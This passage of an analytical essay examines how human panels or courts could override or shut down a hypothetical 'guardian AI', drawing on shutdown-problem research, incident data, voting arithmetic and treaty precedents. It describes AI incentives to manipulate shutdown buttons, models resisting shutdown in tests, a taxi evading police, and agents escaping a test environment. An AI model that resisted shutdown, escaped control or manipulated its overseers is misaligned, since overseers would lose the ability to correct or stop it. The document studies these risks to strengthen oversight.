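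Thorstad notes that some replies to Thornley reject the last assumption, and introduces the subject with a dog that would eat something foul but drops it when its owner asks. A guardian could likewise prefer to enforce its ruling until a valid order arrives, and then prefer to stop. That would solve only part of the problem, because the guardian might still have a reason to keep the scientists from sending the order.

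In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people can halt AI systems, Perez (2026) concludes from Thornley's three theorems that qualities that make an AI useful, such as telling options apart and giving weight to the future, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate its shutdown button, even when it must give something up to do so. A patient guardian might sacrifice several drones today to avoid a suspension next year. Thornley has since proposed training AI systems to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Such a guardian would not fight its overseers, but it might not use any resources to fend off saboteurs either, so people would have to protect it.

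Another approach gives stop orders absolute priority. Perez reports that Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that an ordinary scale of values cannot express the rule that evading shutdown is never permissible. A guardian that loses 1,000 points for disobedience will still disobey to prevent a plague that it scores at −2,000. The designer has to rank the stop order above every other goal, however much is at stake. Their solution also requires surroundings that can cope safely when the AI stops, which communities without any other police would not have.

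Thorstad doubts that the arguments for expecting AIs to resist shutdown show as much as many researchers think. Staying switched on helps an AI achieve many goals taken individually, but an AI may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the benefit of staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that theorems by Alex Turner and colleagues describe what would happen under most possible sets of values, which reveals little about how a particular AI will behave. Some leading AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, but the situations were artificial, and clearer instructions often reduced or ended the resistance.

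These objections weaken the prediction that advanced AI will generally resist shutdown. They offer less reassurance to the twelve communities, which need assurance about the one system that controls most of the force in their world. Thorstad also warns that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a "safety tax" by making the AI worse at its work. A guardian weakened in this way could overlook a real weapons laboratory.

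Rost finds something paradoxical in a superintelligence that accepts limits it could overcome. It might value accepting them, but engineers would then have to solve the general problem of giving an AI the right values. Engineers might instead build physical limits that no intelligence could get around, but nobody has demonstrated such limits for a superintelligence. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the AI could decide through reasoning to accept correction, because its role depends on human trust. A guardian with roughly human judgement would be easier to limit, since it may be unable to defeat a well-made switch.

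### Who decides that an order is valid

Even a guardian that never resists a valid order needs its orders to come from the right people. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator's rights at the request of a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. An equally trusting guardian would obey anyone who could impersonate the three scientists. But if the guardian examines every order before obeying it, it can find something wrong with the ones that would stop it.

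Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its AI model Claude lets Claude judge some orders but limits how it may respond. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It may object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but it may not use deception, sabotage or escape to resist shutdown or retraining. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive, but it still should not resist shutdown. If its legitimate overseers disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say.

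Passivity is fairly safe for an AI that answers questions or writes software. It is more dangerous for a guardian, because an attacker could disable enforcement in all twelve communities by convincing the guardian that somebody had taken it over. The constitution's distinction between refusing to act and refusing to stop is still useful. A guardian could be allowed to refuse an order to storm the laboratory, but not an order to leave it alone.

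*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, so that powerful people cannot use them as "AI henchmen". A guardian built this way would reject a suspension from an official who had no legal power to order one. But it would also interpret the law that limits its own power, which brings back the problem with vague conditions for suspension.

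Perez would have a mechanism outside the AI authenticate the order, check that the sender is entitled to that particular intervention, and carry it out. The AI should not be able to judge whether a valid command binds it or to disable the mechanism. This deals best with a guardian that looks for excuses to disobey, but it gives power to whoever maintains the mechanism, and scientists acting under threat could still send a valid order.

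A guardian could combine these approaches. An external device would handle orders to stop, and the guardian would apply the law to orders to use force. A forged stop order would then leave the communities unprotected for a time, which is a serious harm, but it would not give the forger control of the machines.

### Four questions and six places to halt

According to Perez, arrangements for stopping a machine have to answer four questions:

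1. What is it technically possible to stop, and what damage could the stop do?
2. Who has the authority to stop it?
3. What evidence justifies stopping it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in that decision?

An escalator is easy to stop. It has a red button, anyone may press it, the danger is visible, and recognising it takes no special training. The laboratory case is harder in all four respects. A technician may know that the vats contain a vaccine strain but have no right to address the panel. The panel may have the authority to suspend the closure but depend on the guardian for its evidence.

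Halting an AI agent is also technically harder than halting an escalator, because the agent's activity is spread over several places. Perez identifies six of them:

| Place | What a halt there achieves | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | It produces no new output | Instructions it has already sent |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses access to a tool | The agent may retry or find another route |
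| The server running the agent's program | That program stops | Someone may restart it elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model stops answering | The program and the commands it has issued |
| The processors | The system loses computing power | Effects already produced elsewhere |
| The power supply | The local equipment stops | Effects elsewhere, while records may be lost |

Different companies often control these places, so no single company can stop everything. Chips that need periodically renewed permission to run could partly solve this problem at the processors. In the laboratory case, the scientists might stop the guardian's model but leave a drone with an instruction to burn the virus stocks on the tenth day, so their order has to reach the drone as well. Perez recommends a compulsory delay before some irreversible actions, and the ten days between locking the building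 and burning the stocks provide one.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone or anything stops an AI system that is causing harm. The data came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Excluding incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

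In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. An apology, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 209 came from companies, government agencies, courts or infrastructure providers, and 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system.

Perez then examined the 972 cases without a stop. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but lacked a necessary element, which was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. The balance reverses among autonomous systems that caused physical harm, which resemble a guardian. For these, the missing element was technical in 22 cases and legal in only 2.

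The database collects things that went wrong, so quiet, successful interventions are less likely to appear in it, and the 80% figure does not measure how often people fail to stop AI systems in general. The two models' classifications matched on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez resolved the differences mainly through personal review and rules fixed in advance. Perez also re-examined 24 mostly difficult cases on which the classifications had matched, and changed five. The large share of legal gaps depends heavily on a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, and the result for autonomous systems that caused physical harm is based on only 24 incidents.

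Resisting a stop was the rarest problem in the record, occurring in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. However, the data end in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems.

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system. Only three of those apply to a system in operation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a way to interrupt high-risk systems but gives no public authority the power to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would give an official such a power. The founders of a guardian could give someone this power by naming an override holder in the constitution. They would also have to require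 every company that runs part of the system to keep its own means of stopping it and to use them when the holder orders it to.

### When stopping costs too much

Stopping a guardian AI abruptly can be dangerous. Operators shut down a chemical plant in a set order because cutting the power may release the gas they were trying to contain. The danger in stopping a guardian comes from what communities gave up because they expected it to protect them. After twenty years without a war, they may have disbanded their police and lost the people who knew how to investigate a laboratory.

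In the bargaining example, the twelve communities would lose 10 units each, or 120 in all, if they suspended all enforcement for a month to save a laboratory worth 6 to its owner. They would lose less by accepting nineteen mistakes of that size every month. If they kept enough police of their own that the guardian's protection was worth only 1 unit to each, they would lose 12 in a suspension, and three mistakes a month would justify it.

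People can come to depend on a guardian AI without anyone deciding that they should. Rost describes three ways a capable AI's role expands. Legislatures give it more tasks because it performed the earlier ones well. In a crisis it acts beyond its mandate, and people approve the action afterwards because it worked. The boundaries of its role are also vague, so enforcing a ban on pandemic weapons can lead it to supervise hospitals, farms and universities. Each step may be reasonable and lawful, but each makes suspending the AI more disruptive.

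*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, the twelve communities could have a guardian that obeys every order and still be unable to keep themselves safe for a week without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that people can delegate to an AI and still have control, as long as they keep realistic ways to replace it or revise the arrangement.

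Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption. The equivalent for the communities would be a small police force, independent inspectors and regular practice in working without the guardian. However, a force strong enough to keep order during a suspension might also be strong enough to attack a neighbouring community. Limits on its size and weapons would reduce that risk, but the guardian would probably be the one enforcing them.

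### Checks that fail together

Rost argues that measures such as public explanations, audits and a right of appeal stop working as separate safeguards, and so cannot compensate for a weak switch, when the AI's abilities far exceed those of the people it governs. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its officials, judge its record on inflation and appoint new leaders, but all of this requires overseers who can assess the bank's work. If nobody can assess an AI's work, the public cannot judge its explanations, auditors cannot evaluate its performance, and people who appeal cannot show that it was wrong.

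Suppose three checks each miss a faulty ruling one time in five. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it only once in 125 cases. But if all three rely on the guardian's own account of what is in the vats, they may miss the same faults, and the chance that all three fail rises to one in five.

Rost considers the objection that this conclusion is circular. The standards come from democratic theory, which requires people to understand and contest the decisions of those who govern them, and a system that Rost defines as far beyond human ability seems bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, and a secret sentencing algorithm partly fails the one for legitimacy. Rost also accepts that some failures may reveal a limit of the theory, which has always assumed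 that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds.

The mixed results show that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but they do not fully answer the objection, because the conclusion about a superintelligent guardian still depends largely on how that case is defined. The argument applies less automatically to a guardian with roughly human judgement. Experts could often check its rulings without following its reasoning, by taking their own samples from the laboratory and testing them. They would need access to the building before the guardian burns the stocks, and equipment that the guardian does not control.

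## How many must agree, and what happens if nobody acts

A group that can override a guardian AI needs a threshold, the number of members who must agree before the guardian stops. It also needs a default, which is what the guardian does if too few members vote. A poor choice of either can lead even a careful, honest panel to stop the wrong rulings or none.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose each of the twelve communities, whatever its size, sends one member with one vote to a panel. Each member has a 10% chance of voting to stop a ruling that is right, and a 10% chance of failing to vote to stop one that is wrong. Suppose also that the mistakes are independent, so one member's error doesn't make another's more likely.

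In a body of *n* members who each vote to stop with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them do so is

*P* = Σ *C*(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, adding the terms from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

Here *C*(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*, so there are *C*(12, 4) = 495 ways to pick four members out of twelve. The chance that a particular four vote wrongly and the other eight vote correctly is 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁸, or about 0.0043%, so the chance of exactly four mistakes is about 2.1%. Including the chances of five or more mistakes, the risk of a wrongful override is 2.6% when four votes are enough to stop the guardian. At the same threshold, a needed override fails only if at least nine members wrongly vote against it, which happens about once in six million cases.

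| Votes needed to stop | Chance of stopping a right ruling | Chance of letting a wrong ruling stand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | Almost zero |
| 4 | 2.6% | 0.00002% |
| 7 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 9 | 0.00002% | 2.6% |
| 12 | Almost zero | 72% |

Raising the threshold from four to seven makes wrongful overrides about 500 times rarer, while missed overrides remain very unlikely. A threshold of nine swaps the two risks of a threshold of four, so missed overrides become the more likely error. If one vote is enough, someone will block most of the guardian's justified rulings, and if all twelve must agree, someone will let most of its mistakes stand. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made similar calculations for councils of key holders.

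### When members err together

Any real panel would be less reliable than the middle of that table suggests, because members who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Checks that all rely on the guardian's own account have the same problem.

Suppose that in 2% of cases one cause, such as a forged laboratory record, leads every member to the wrong answer, and that their mistakes are independent in the other 98%. With a threshold of seven, the chance of a wrongful override is then

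0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.02

That is about 400 times the earlier figure. No threshold can bring the risk below 2%, because in those cases all twelve members make the same mistake, which satisfies even a unanimity rule. Adding members doesn't help either. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (1991), the economist Sah discusses a theorem that enough unreliable parts, suitably arranged, can make a completely reliable system, but objects that this would take infinitely many parts. With a shared cause of error, even infinitely many members would be wrong 2% of the time.

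A shared cause will often make only one kind of error more likely. If the laboratory's owners deceive everyone with a false story about vaccines, the 2% applies to wrongful overrides, and missed overrides become slightly rarer. If a faulty sensor makes vaccine strains look like weapons, the 2% applies to missed overrides. Founders who expect the guardian's own evidence to be the main source of shared error should therefore worry most about missed overrides.

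A higher threshold makes it harder for a small group to stop the guardian, but easier for that group to protect a bad ruling. Suppose that in 2% of cases a bribe makes four allied members vote to stop a justified ruling. If four votes are enough, those members can stop the guardian by themselves. With a threshold of seven, three of the other eight must also err, and the overall chance of a wrongful override is about 0.08%. But the same four might instead refuse to stop a wrong ruling, perhaps because a neighbour has paid them to let the laboratory close. Seven of the other eight would then have to vote to stop it, and the overall chance of a missed override would be about 0.4%.

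### The best threshold for a fallible committee

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), examines how many members of a committee should have to approve a project when each member sometimes accepts bad projects and rejects good ones. Their mathematics applies to a guardian if stopping one of its rulings is treated as accepting a project. Stopping a wrong ruling is then a good project, and stopping a right ruling is a bad one.

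The best threshold depends on the members' accuracy and on one ratio:

β = (share of rulings that are right × harm from a wrongful override) ÷ (share of rulings that are wrong × harm from a missed override)

The threshold should rise with β, which is higher when wrongful overrides do more harm or when fewer of the guardian's rulings are wrong. If β is 1 and members are equally prone to rejecting correct rulings and accepting wrong ones, a simple majority is best.

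With members who are wrong 10% of the time, a vote to stop is nine times as likely when the ruling is wrong as when it is right. A vote to leave the ruling alone is nine times as likely when it is right. Changing one member's vote from "leave" to "stop" therefore multiplies the odds that the ruling is wrong by 9 × 9, or 81. It follows from Sah and Stiglitz's condition that each extra vote in the threshold is worth requiring only after an 81-fold rise in β. For a panel of twelve:

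- Six votes are best if β is between 1/81 and 1.
- Seven are best if β is between 1 and 81.
- Eight are best if β is between 81 and 6,561.
- All twelve are best only if β is above about 3.5 billion.

If members are accurate and independent, the threshold should stay close to a majority even when one mistake is much worse than the other. The threshold should depend more on the stakes when members are less accurate. If they are wrong 30% of the time, changing one vote multiplies the odds by only about 5.4, so the same change in β moves the best threshold further from a majority.

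The result assumes that all members want the same thing and disagree only because their information differs. Communities with different religions or trading partners may also disagree about how much a closed laboratory matters. Sah and Stiglitz show that, under certain conditions, members have no reason to vote against their own evidence. But they leave out members who vote the same way whatever the evidence shows, and a panel drawn from twelve governments will probably include some.

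They also compare committees with chains of command. A stop order that three officials must approve in turn effectively requires a unanimous vote of three. If each official wrongly rejects 10% of justified orders, about 27% never reach the guardian. A chain also takes longer than a committee whose members consider the case at the same time, which matters when the machines will reach the laboratory within a day.

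### Separate thresholds for suspension and reversal

A body can set a lower threshold for suspending a ruling than for reversing it. A wrongful suspension causes a two-week delay, while a wrongful reversal is permanent, and failing to suspend a ruling when necessary may let the guardian destroy the evidence.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one ruling in twenty is wrong. For a suspension, suppose that a missed one does 20 times as much harm as a wrongful one, which makes β 0.95. For a reversal, suppose that a wrongful one does 50 times as much harm as a missed one, which makes β 950. The best thresholds for a panel of twelve are then:

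| Members' mistakes | Votes to suspend | Votes to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in both directions | 6 | 8 |
| 30% in both directions | 6 | 11 |
| 2% wrongly vote to stop, 40% fail to | 3 | 5 |

The bottom row describes members who rely on the guardian's evidence and seldom doubt it. They rarely object without good reason, so a few objections are a strong sign that something is wrong. Such a panel would let a third of wrong rulings stand with a threshold of seven, but only about 0.3% with a threshold of three.

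In the middle row, a panel that needs eleven votes would reverse only about 9% of wrong rulings. That is still its best threshold, because its members are too unreliable for the stakes, but the override would rarely help communities. Better evidence would help them more than a different threshold. If a two-week suspension lets independent experts test the samples and cuts each member's error rate from 30% to 10%, the best threshold for reversal falls to eight, and the panel reverses more than 99% of wrong rulings, provided the remaining errors are independent. This is a good reason to make suspension easier than reversal.

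A threshold that suits a reliable guardian can also be too high for a damaged one. If a fault makes half of all rulings wrong instead of one in twenty, β for a reversal falls from 950 to 50. The best threshold for the less accurate panel is then nine votes, at which it would reverse about half of the wrong rulings. The panel was set up for such an emergency, but it will reverse only 9% of the wrong rulings if the constitution still requires eleven votes.

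### What an absent member's vote is worth

These calculations assume that every member votes. The panel of twelve could use either of two rules. Under one, the guardian enforces a ruling unless at least seven members vote to stop it, and under the other, it enforces a ruling only if at least six vote to let it proceed. If all twelve members vote and none abstains, the two rules always give the same result.

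Suppose that a storm or a cyberattack keeps five members from voting, and that the other seven are each wrong 10% of the time. If stopping takes seven votes, all seven must agree, and 52% of wrong rulings will stand. If proceeding takes six votes, any two members can prevent it, so 15% of right rulings will be stopped but almost no wrong ones will go ahead. If nobody can vote, the default applies, so the machines close the laboratory if stopping requires votes and wait outside if proceeding requires them.

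People who want a particular outcome can exploit the rule for what happens when the panel does not act. If the guardian needs permission to act, a weapons maker would gain from jamming the panel's communications. If the guardian acts unless stopped, someone who has fed it false evidence against a rival's laboratory would gain from jamming them.

The guardian could use a different default for each step of a ruling. Since only burning the stocks is irreversible, it might lock the laboratory unless the panel objects, but burn the stocks only if the panel approves. If the panel failed to meet, the laboratory would stay locked and the evidence would remain intact. The community would still lose vaccines while it waited, and anyone who could keep the panel from meeting could make that wait very long.

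### Inspections for chemical weapons and nuclear tests

States have written both kinds of default into arms control treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection", a short-notice search of a site in another member state. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all members of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The Council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, and anyone who abstains or stays away in effect supports the inspection. The Council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state takes part in the decision, and the Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors.

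No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The OPCW, which carries out the convention, recounts repeated calls from its member states to stay ready for one (OPCW, 2025). A week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead. The rule made inspections very hard to block, but none could begin until a government was willing to ask for one. A guardian would open its own cases, so enforcement would not depend on a request. An override could still go unrequested if the communities entitled to ask for one were afraid of offending their neighbours.

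The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows an inspection only if enough members of its Executive Council vote for it. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), at least 30 members must vote in favour, and the Council must decide within 96 hours of a request. The Council would have 51 members, so 22 could prevent an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away.

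Once inspectors are at work, the default changes to letting them continue. They send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members (26) votes within 72 hours to end it. If the inspectors later recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two thirds of all members (34) vote to continue. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs a majority in favour.

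Nobody has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force. Several states that must ratify it first have not done so. The approach would still suit a guardian. The rules set separately who bears the burden at each stage, so a minority that could have prevented an inspection from starting cannot end one that is already collecting evidence.

### Trade rulings that only the winner can save

The World Trade Organization has a default that is almost impossible to overturn. When a panel rules on a trade dispute, the members adopt its report within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus not to adopt it. The rules, as published by the Parliament of Australia, define consensus as the absence of a formal objection from any member present. The country that won the case can therefore save the ruling by objecting to its rejection. *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*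 describes this "negative consensus" as a major difference from GATT, the earlier trade system. Under GATT, adoption needed consensus, so the losing country could block it.

Members have regularly adopted reports under the WTO rule since 1995 and have never agreed to reject one. The rule stops powerful losers from blocking rulings, but it also protects mistaken rulings, because rejection must be unanimous and the party that gained from the mistake can refuse to agree. If a guardian's rulings stood unless all twelve communities agreed to reverse them, a single community that wanted its rival's laboratory closed could keep a mistaken closure order in force.

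The automatic adoption of reports also depended on the appointment of appeal judges, which was not automatic. Members appoint the judges of the WTO's Appellate Body by ordinary consensus, so any one country can prevent an appointment. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few judges to hear an appeal. Since members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, a country that lost a case could then block the report by filing an appeal that nobody could hear.

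### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but Russia and China could veto any new sanctions in the United Nations Security Council. The agreement solved this by having the Council vote on whether to continue the relief instead of whether to restore the sanctions. Under resolution 2231, a state in the agreement could notify the Council that it believed another party had significantly failed to comply. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that continued the relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the Council did not adopt it, the old sanctions returned automatically.

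UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief, so a permanent member could veto the relief but not the return of sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered this "snapback" in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A second attempt to extend the relief failed a week later by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

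Russia and China deny that the sanctions were restored, although the UN's own staff treat them as restored. In a June 2026 debate, summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, they argued that the three European states had never validly triggered the mechanism. The rule set out what would happen automatically after a valid notification, but members could still dispute whether there had been one. A similar dispute over a guardian could leave its machines with two incompatible instructions. A trigger that a simple device can check, such as a signed request from any one community, would leave less to dispute.

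The snapback also restored a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but it did not appoint the panel's members. That required consensus in the Council, which *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports was never reached. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that eleven members supported. The mandate has ended, but the sanctions remain in effect, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026). The dispute had already affected the rest of the Council's work. In August, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported that members had still not agreed on who would lead the Council's committees that year.

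A panel that can override a guardian needs members, experts and access to the evidence, while the guardian could keep enforcing its rulings without any human appointments. If filling a seat requires everyone's agreement, one community could keep the panel empty without ever voting on a ruling. Founders could prevent this by keeping members in office until their successors arrive, but a community that liked the current members could then keep them there for years by blocking their replacements.

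## A court as override holder

Communities that distrust a panel of their own governments might give the override to a court instead. Its judges would serve fixed terms, take no instructions from the communities that chose them, and hear complaints about the guardian AI's rulings one at a time.

### From complaint to judgment

In the laboratory case, the community's government is the obvious party to apply, but it may not want to if it fears offending its neighbours. The laboratory's owners, its staff and the patients who need the vaccines may have better evidence and stronger reasons to complain. A court that hears only governments would therefore miss some wrong rulings. Most courts turn away people whom a decision doesn't affect, since otherwise anyone could overwhelm the judges with complaints.

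A neighbouring community might complain that the guardian should have closed a laboratory. A court that could order the closure would be directing the guardian's machines, so a court meant only to restrain the guardian has to refuse such cases.

The machines will lock the building within a day, so the application has to reach a duty judge within hours. The judge can't find out what is in the vats in that time, and decides only whether to suspend all or part of the ruling until a full hearing. At that hearing, the community and an advocate for the ruling answer each other's evidence. Experts chosen by the court take and test their own samples, so the judges don't have to rely on the guardian's account. The judges then uphold the ruling or reverse some or all of it, and publish their reasons.

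The case then goes back to the guardian. If the court found that the guardian had underestimated how much live virus a vaccine maker needs, the guardian should also withdraw any rulings against other laboratories that rest on the same mistake. The guardian might also issue a second ruling against the vaccine maker on different grounds. New evidence could justify that, but a guardian that is free to keep issuing new rulings can wear down any opponent. The court could require the guardian to get its permission before a second ruling on the same facts takes effect.

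### Stopping the machines before the hearing

Courts in many countries ask roughly these three questions before they suspend a decision they have not yet fully examined. Does the applicant have a serious case? Is the matter urgent, meaning the applicant would suffer serious harm that a later judgment could not repair? And does that harm outweigh the harm a suspension might do to everyone else?

The laboratory's community can probably pass the first test by showing vaccine orders and production records, because the ban depends on what the virus is for. The other two tests have different results for the ruling's two steps, locking the building and burning the virus stocks. If the building is locked, the community loses some days of production, which it may be able to make up later, but leaving it open could let a weapons maker move the virus out. Burning the stocks can't be undone, and waiting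 a few weeks adds little danger if the locks hold. The judge should therefore let the machines lock the building but forbid them to burn the stocks, and require the guardian to admit the court's experts. A yes-or-no vote on the ruling could not produce such an order. If the locks are unreliable, the judge could instead let the machines burn most of the stocks and keep sealed samples elsewhere.

Legal systems differ on whether a challenged order stays in force until the judge decides. In German administrative law, a challenge to an official order usually suspends it automatically, with exceptions for urgent police measures and some others. In the European Union, by contrast, a challenge in the Court of Justice does not suspend the act, but the court may order a suspension if it thinks the circumstances require one, under Article 278 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*.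 *EU General Court suspends State aid recovery*, by the law firm CMS, explains that suspensions are exceptional because the law presumes EU acts to be lawful. It describes a case in which a Spanish football club did not have to repay about €4.1 million in public aid while it challenged the repayment order. EU judges have recently read the conditions for suspension more flexibly, according to *The availability of interim measures before the General Court*.

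EU law can also keep a regulation in force after a lower EU court annuls it. If somebody appeals, the annulment takes effect only if the appeal fails, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Commission / Rusal Armenal* (2014). Under a similar rule, the laboratory could win its hearing and stay locked for another year while an appeal was pending.

The previous section's invented figures for suspensions allow a rough comparison. One ruling in twenty is wrong, and failing to suspend a wrong ruling does 20 times as much harm as suspending a right one. If somebody challenges all of the guardian's next 100 rulings, the results on average are:

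| Rule | Right rulings suspended | Wrong rulings left in force | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every challenge suspends | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| No challenge suspends | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| A judge decides, and errs 30% of the time | 28.5 | 1.5 | 58.5 |
| A judge decides, and errs 10% of the time | 9.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 |

Even a hurried judge who is wrong in three cases out of ten does much better than either fixed rule. The figures in the table are for a judge who rules in time, but one of the fixed rules still applies until the ruling. Automatic suspension would also attract challenges from weapons makers who expect to lose but want the extra week it would give them.

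A sensible compromise is to set the default separately for each step, as a panel could, so that a complaint automatically delays the burning but not the closure of the building. The presumption that the guardian's rulings are lawful should also depend on its record. It is reasonable while one ruling in twenty is wrong, but not after a fault has made half of them wrong.

### The case for judges

In *Federalist 78*, a 1788 essay urging Americans to ratify their constitution, Alexander Hamilton called the courts the branch least dangerous to political rights. The executive "holds the sword of the community" and the legislature controls its money. Courts, he wrote, have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and they need the executive's help even to carry out their judgments.

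Two features of courts support this argument. Judges act only when somebody brings a case, so they cannot go looking for rulings to reverse. They also have to give reasons, unlike the Polish deputies who broke up parliaments with the liberum veto, and this makes favouritism easier to detect. If judges reopen an ally's laboratory and leave a rival's closed, they have to explain the difference in public, and lawyers will compare the two judgments.

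Hamilton was answering Brutus, the pen name of an opponent of the constitution. Brutus had warned that nobody would be able to correct the Supreme Court's mistakes, and that its judges would gradually extend their own powers and those of the national government. American history partly supports both writers. The court still has no army, but since 1803 it has claimed the power to strike down federal laws, and governments have mostly accepted its decisions.

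Hamilton's argument is weaker for a court that oversees a guardian AI, because an obedient guardian would use force on the judges' orders. The communities can limit this power by allowing the court to issue only orders to stop. Such orders are also the easiest to enforce against a guardian that disobeys, because a separate device can halt a machine but cannot make it return seized equipment or open a door to the court's experts. The court would need its own inspectors and keys to recover the equipment or let its experts in.

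Somebody also has to choose the judges. If each of the twelve communities names one, no single community controls the court, but a judge who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please the government at home. Hamilton's solution was to let judges serve for life unless they misbehave. This protects honest judges, but it keeps a corrupt one in place for decades if nobody can prove the corruption. A single long term avoids both problems fairly well. Outsiders could appoint some of the judges, as they do in Bosnia, unless the guardian covers the whole world and there are no outsiders.

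The number of judges who hear a case matters as much as who appointed them. Suppose someone has bribed four of a court's twelve judges, and the court picks judges for each case by lot. A single duty judge will be one of the four a third of the time. The bribed judges will form a majority on 24% of three-judge panels and 7% of seven-judge panels, but never when all twelve sit. An order needed within hours still realistically has to come from a single judge, so it should expire after a few days unless a larger panel confirms it.

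### Kadi and the UN sanctions list

Judges can sometimes force a powerful body to accept review even when they have no authority over it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a committee of the United Nations Security Council greatly expanded its list of people and organisations it associated with al-Qaida and the Taliban. Every member state had to freeze the assets of those listed. Those listed had no independent body to appeal to, and the committee removed names only by consensus, so one government on the committee could keep somebody on the list indefinitely.

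In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe. Kadi sued over the EU regulation that froze them. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that it could not review the Security Council's decision but could review the EU's own regulation. It annulled the regulation as applied to Kadi, largely because he had never seen the evidence against him and so could not defend himself. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

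Before the three months were up, the European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again. A lower EU court annulled that decision in 2010, but his assets stayed frozen while the EU institutions appealed. The UN committee took Kadi off its list in October 2012, and the Court of Justice rejected the appeals in July 2013, almost twelve years after the original listing. Kadi won both cases, but neither judgment released his money.

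The litigation changed the sanctions system more than it changed Kadi's own case. The Security Council needed European governments and banks to freeze assets in Europe, and it risked losing their help if European courts kept annulling the freezes. Partly for this reason, in 2009 it created an independent United Nations Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the al-Qaida list, which now also covers the Islamic State group.

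At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee, which still needed consensus to remove a name. The Security Council reversed that default in 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions now end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all its members agree to keep them or one member refers the case to the Council. After a referral, the sanctions continue until the Council decides. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list.

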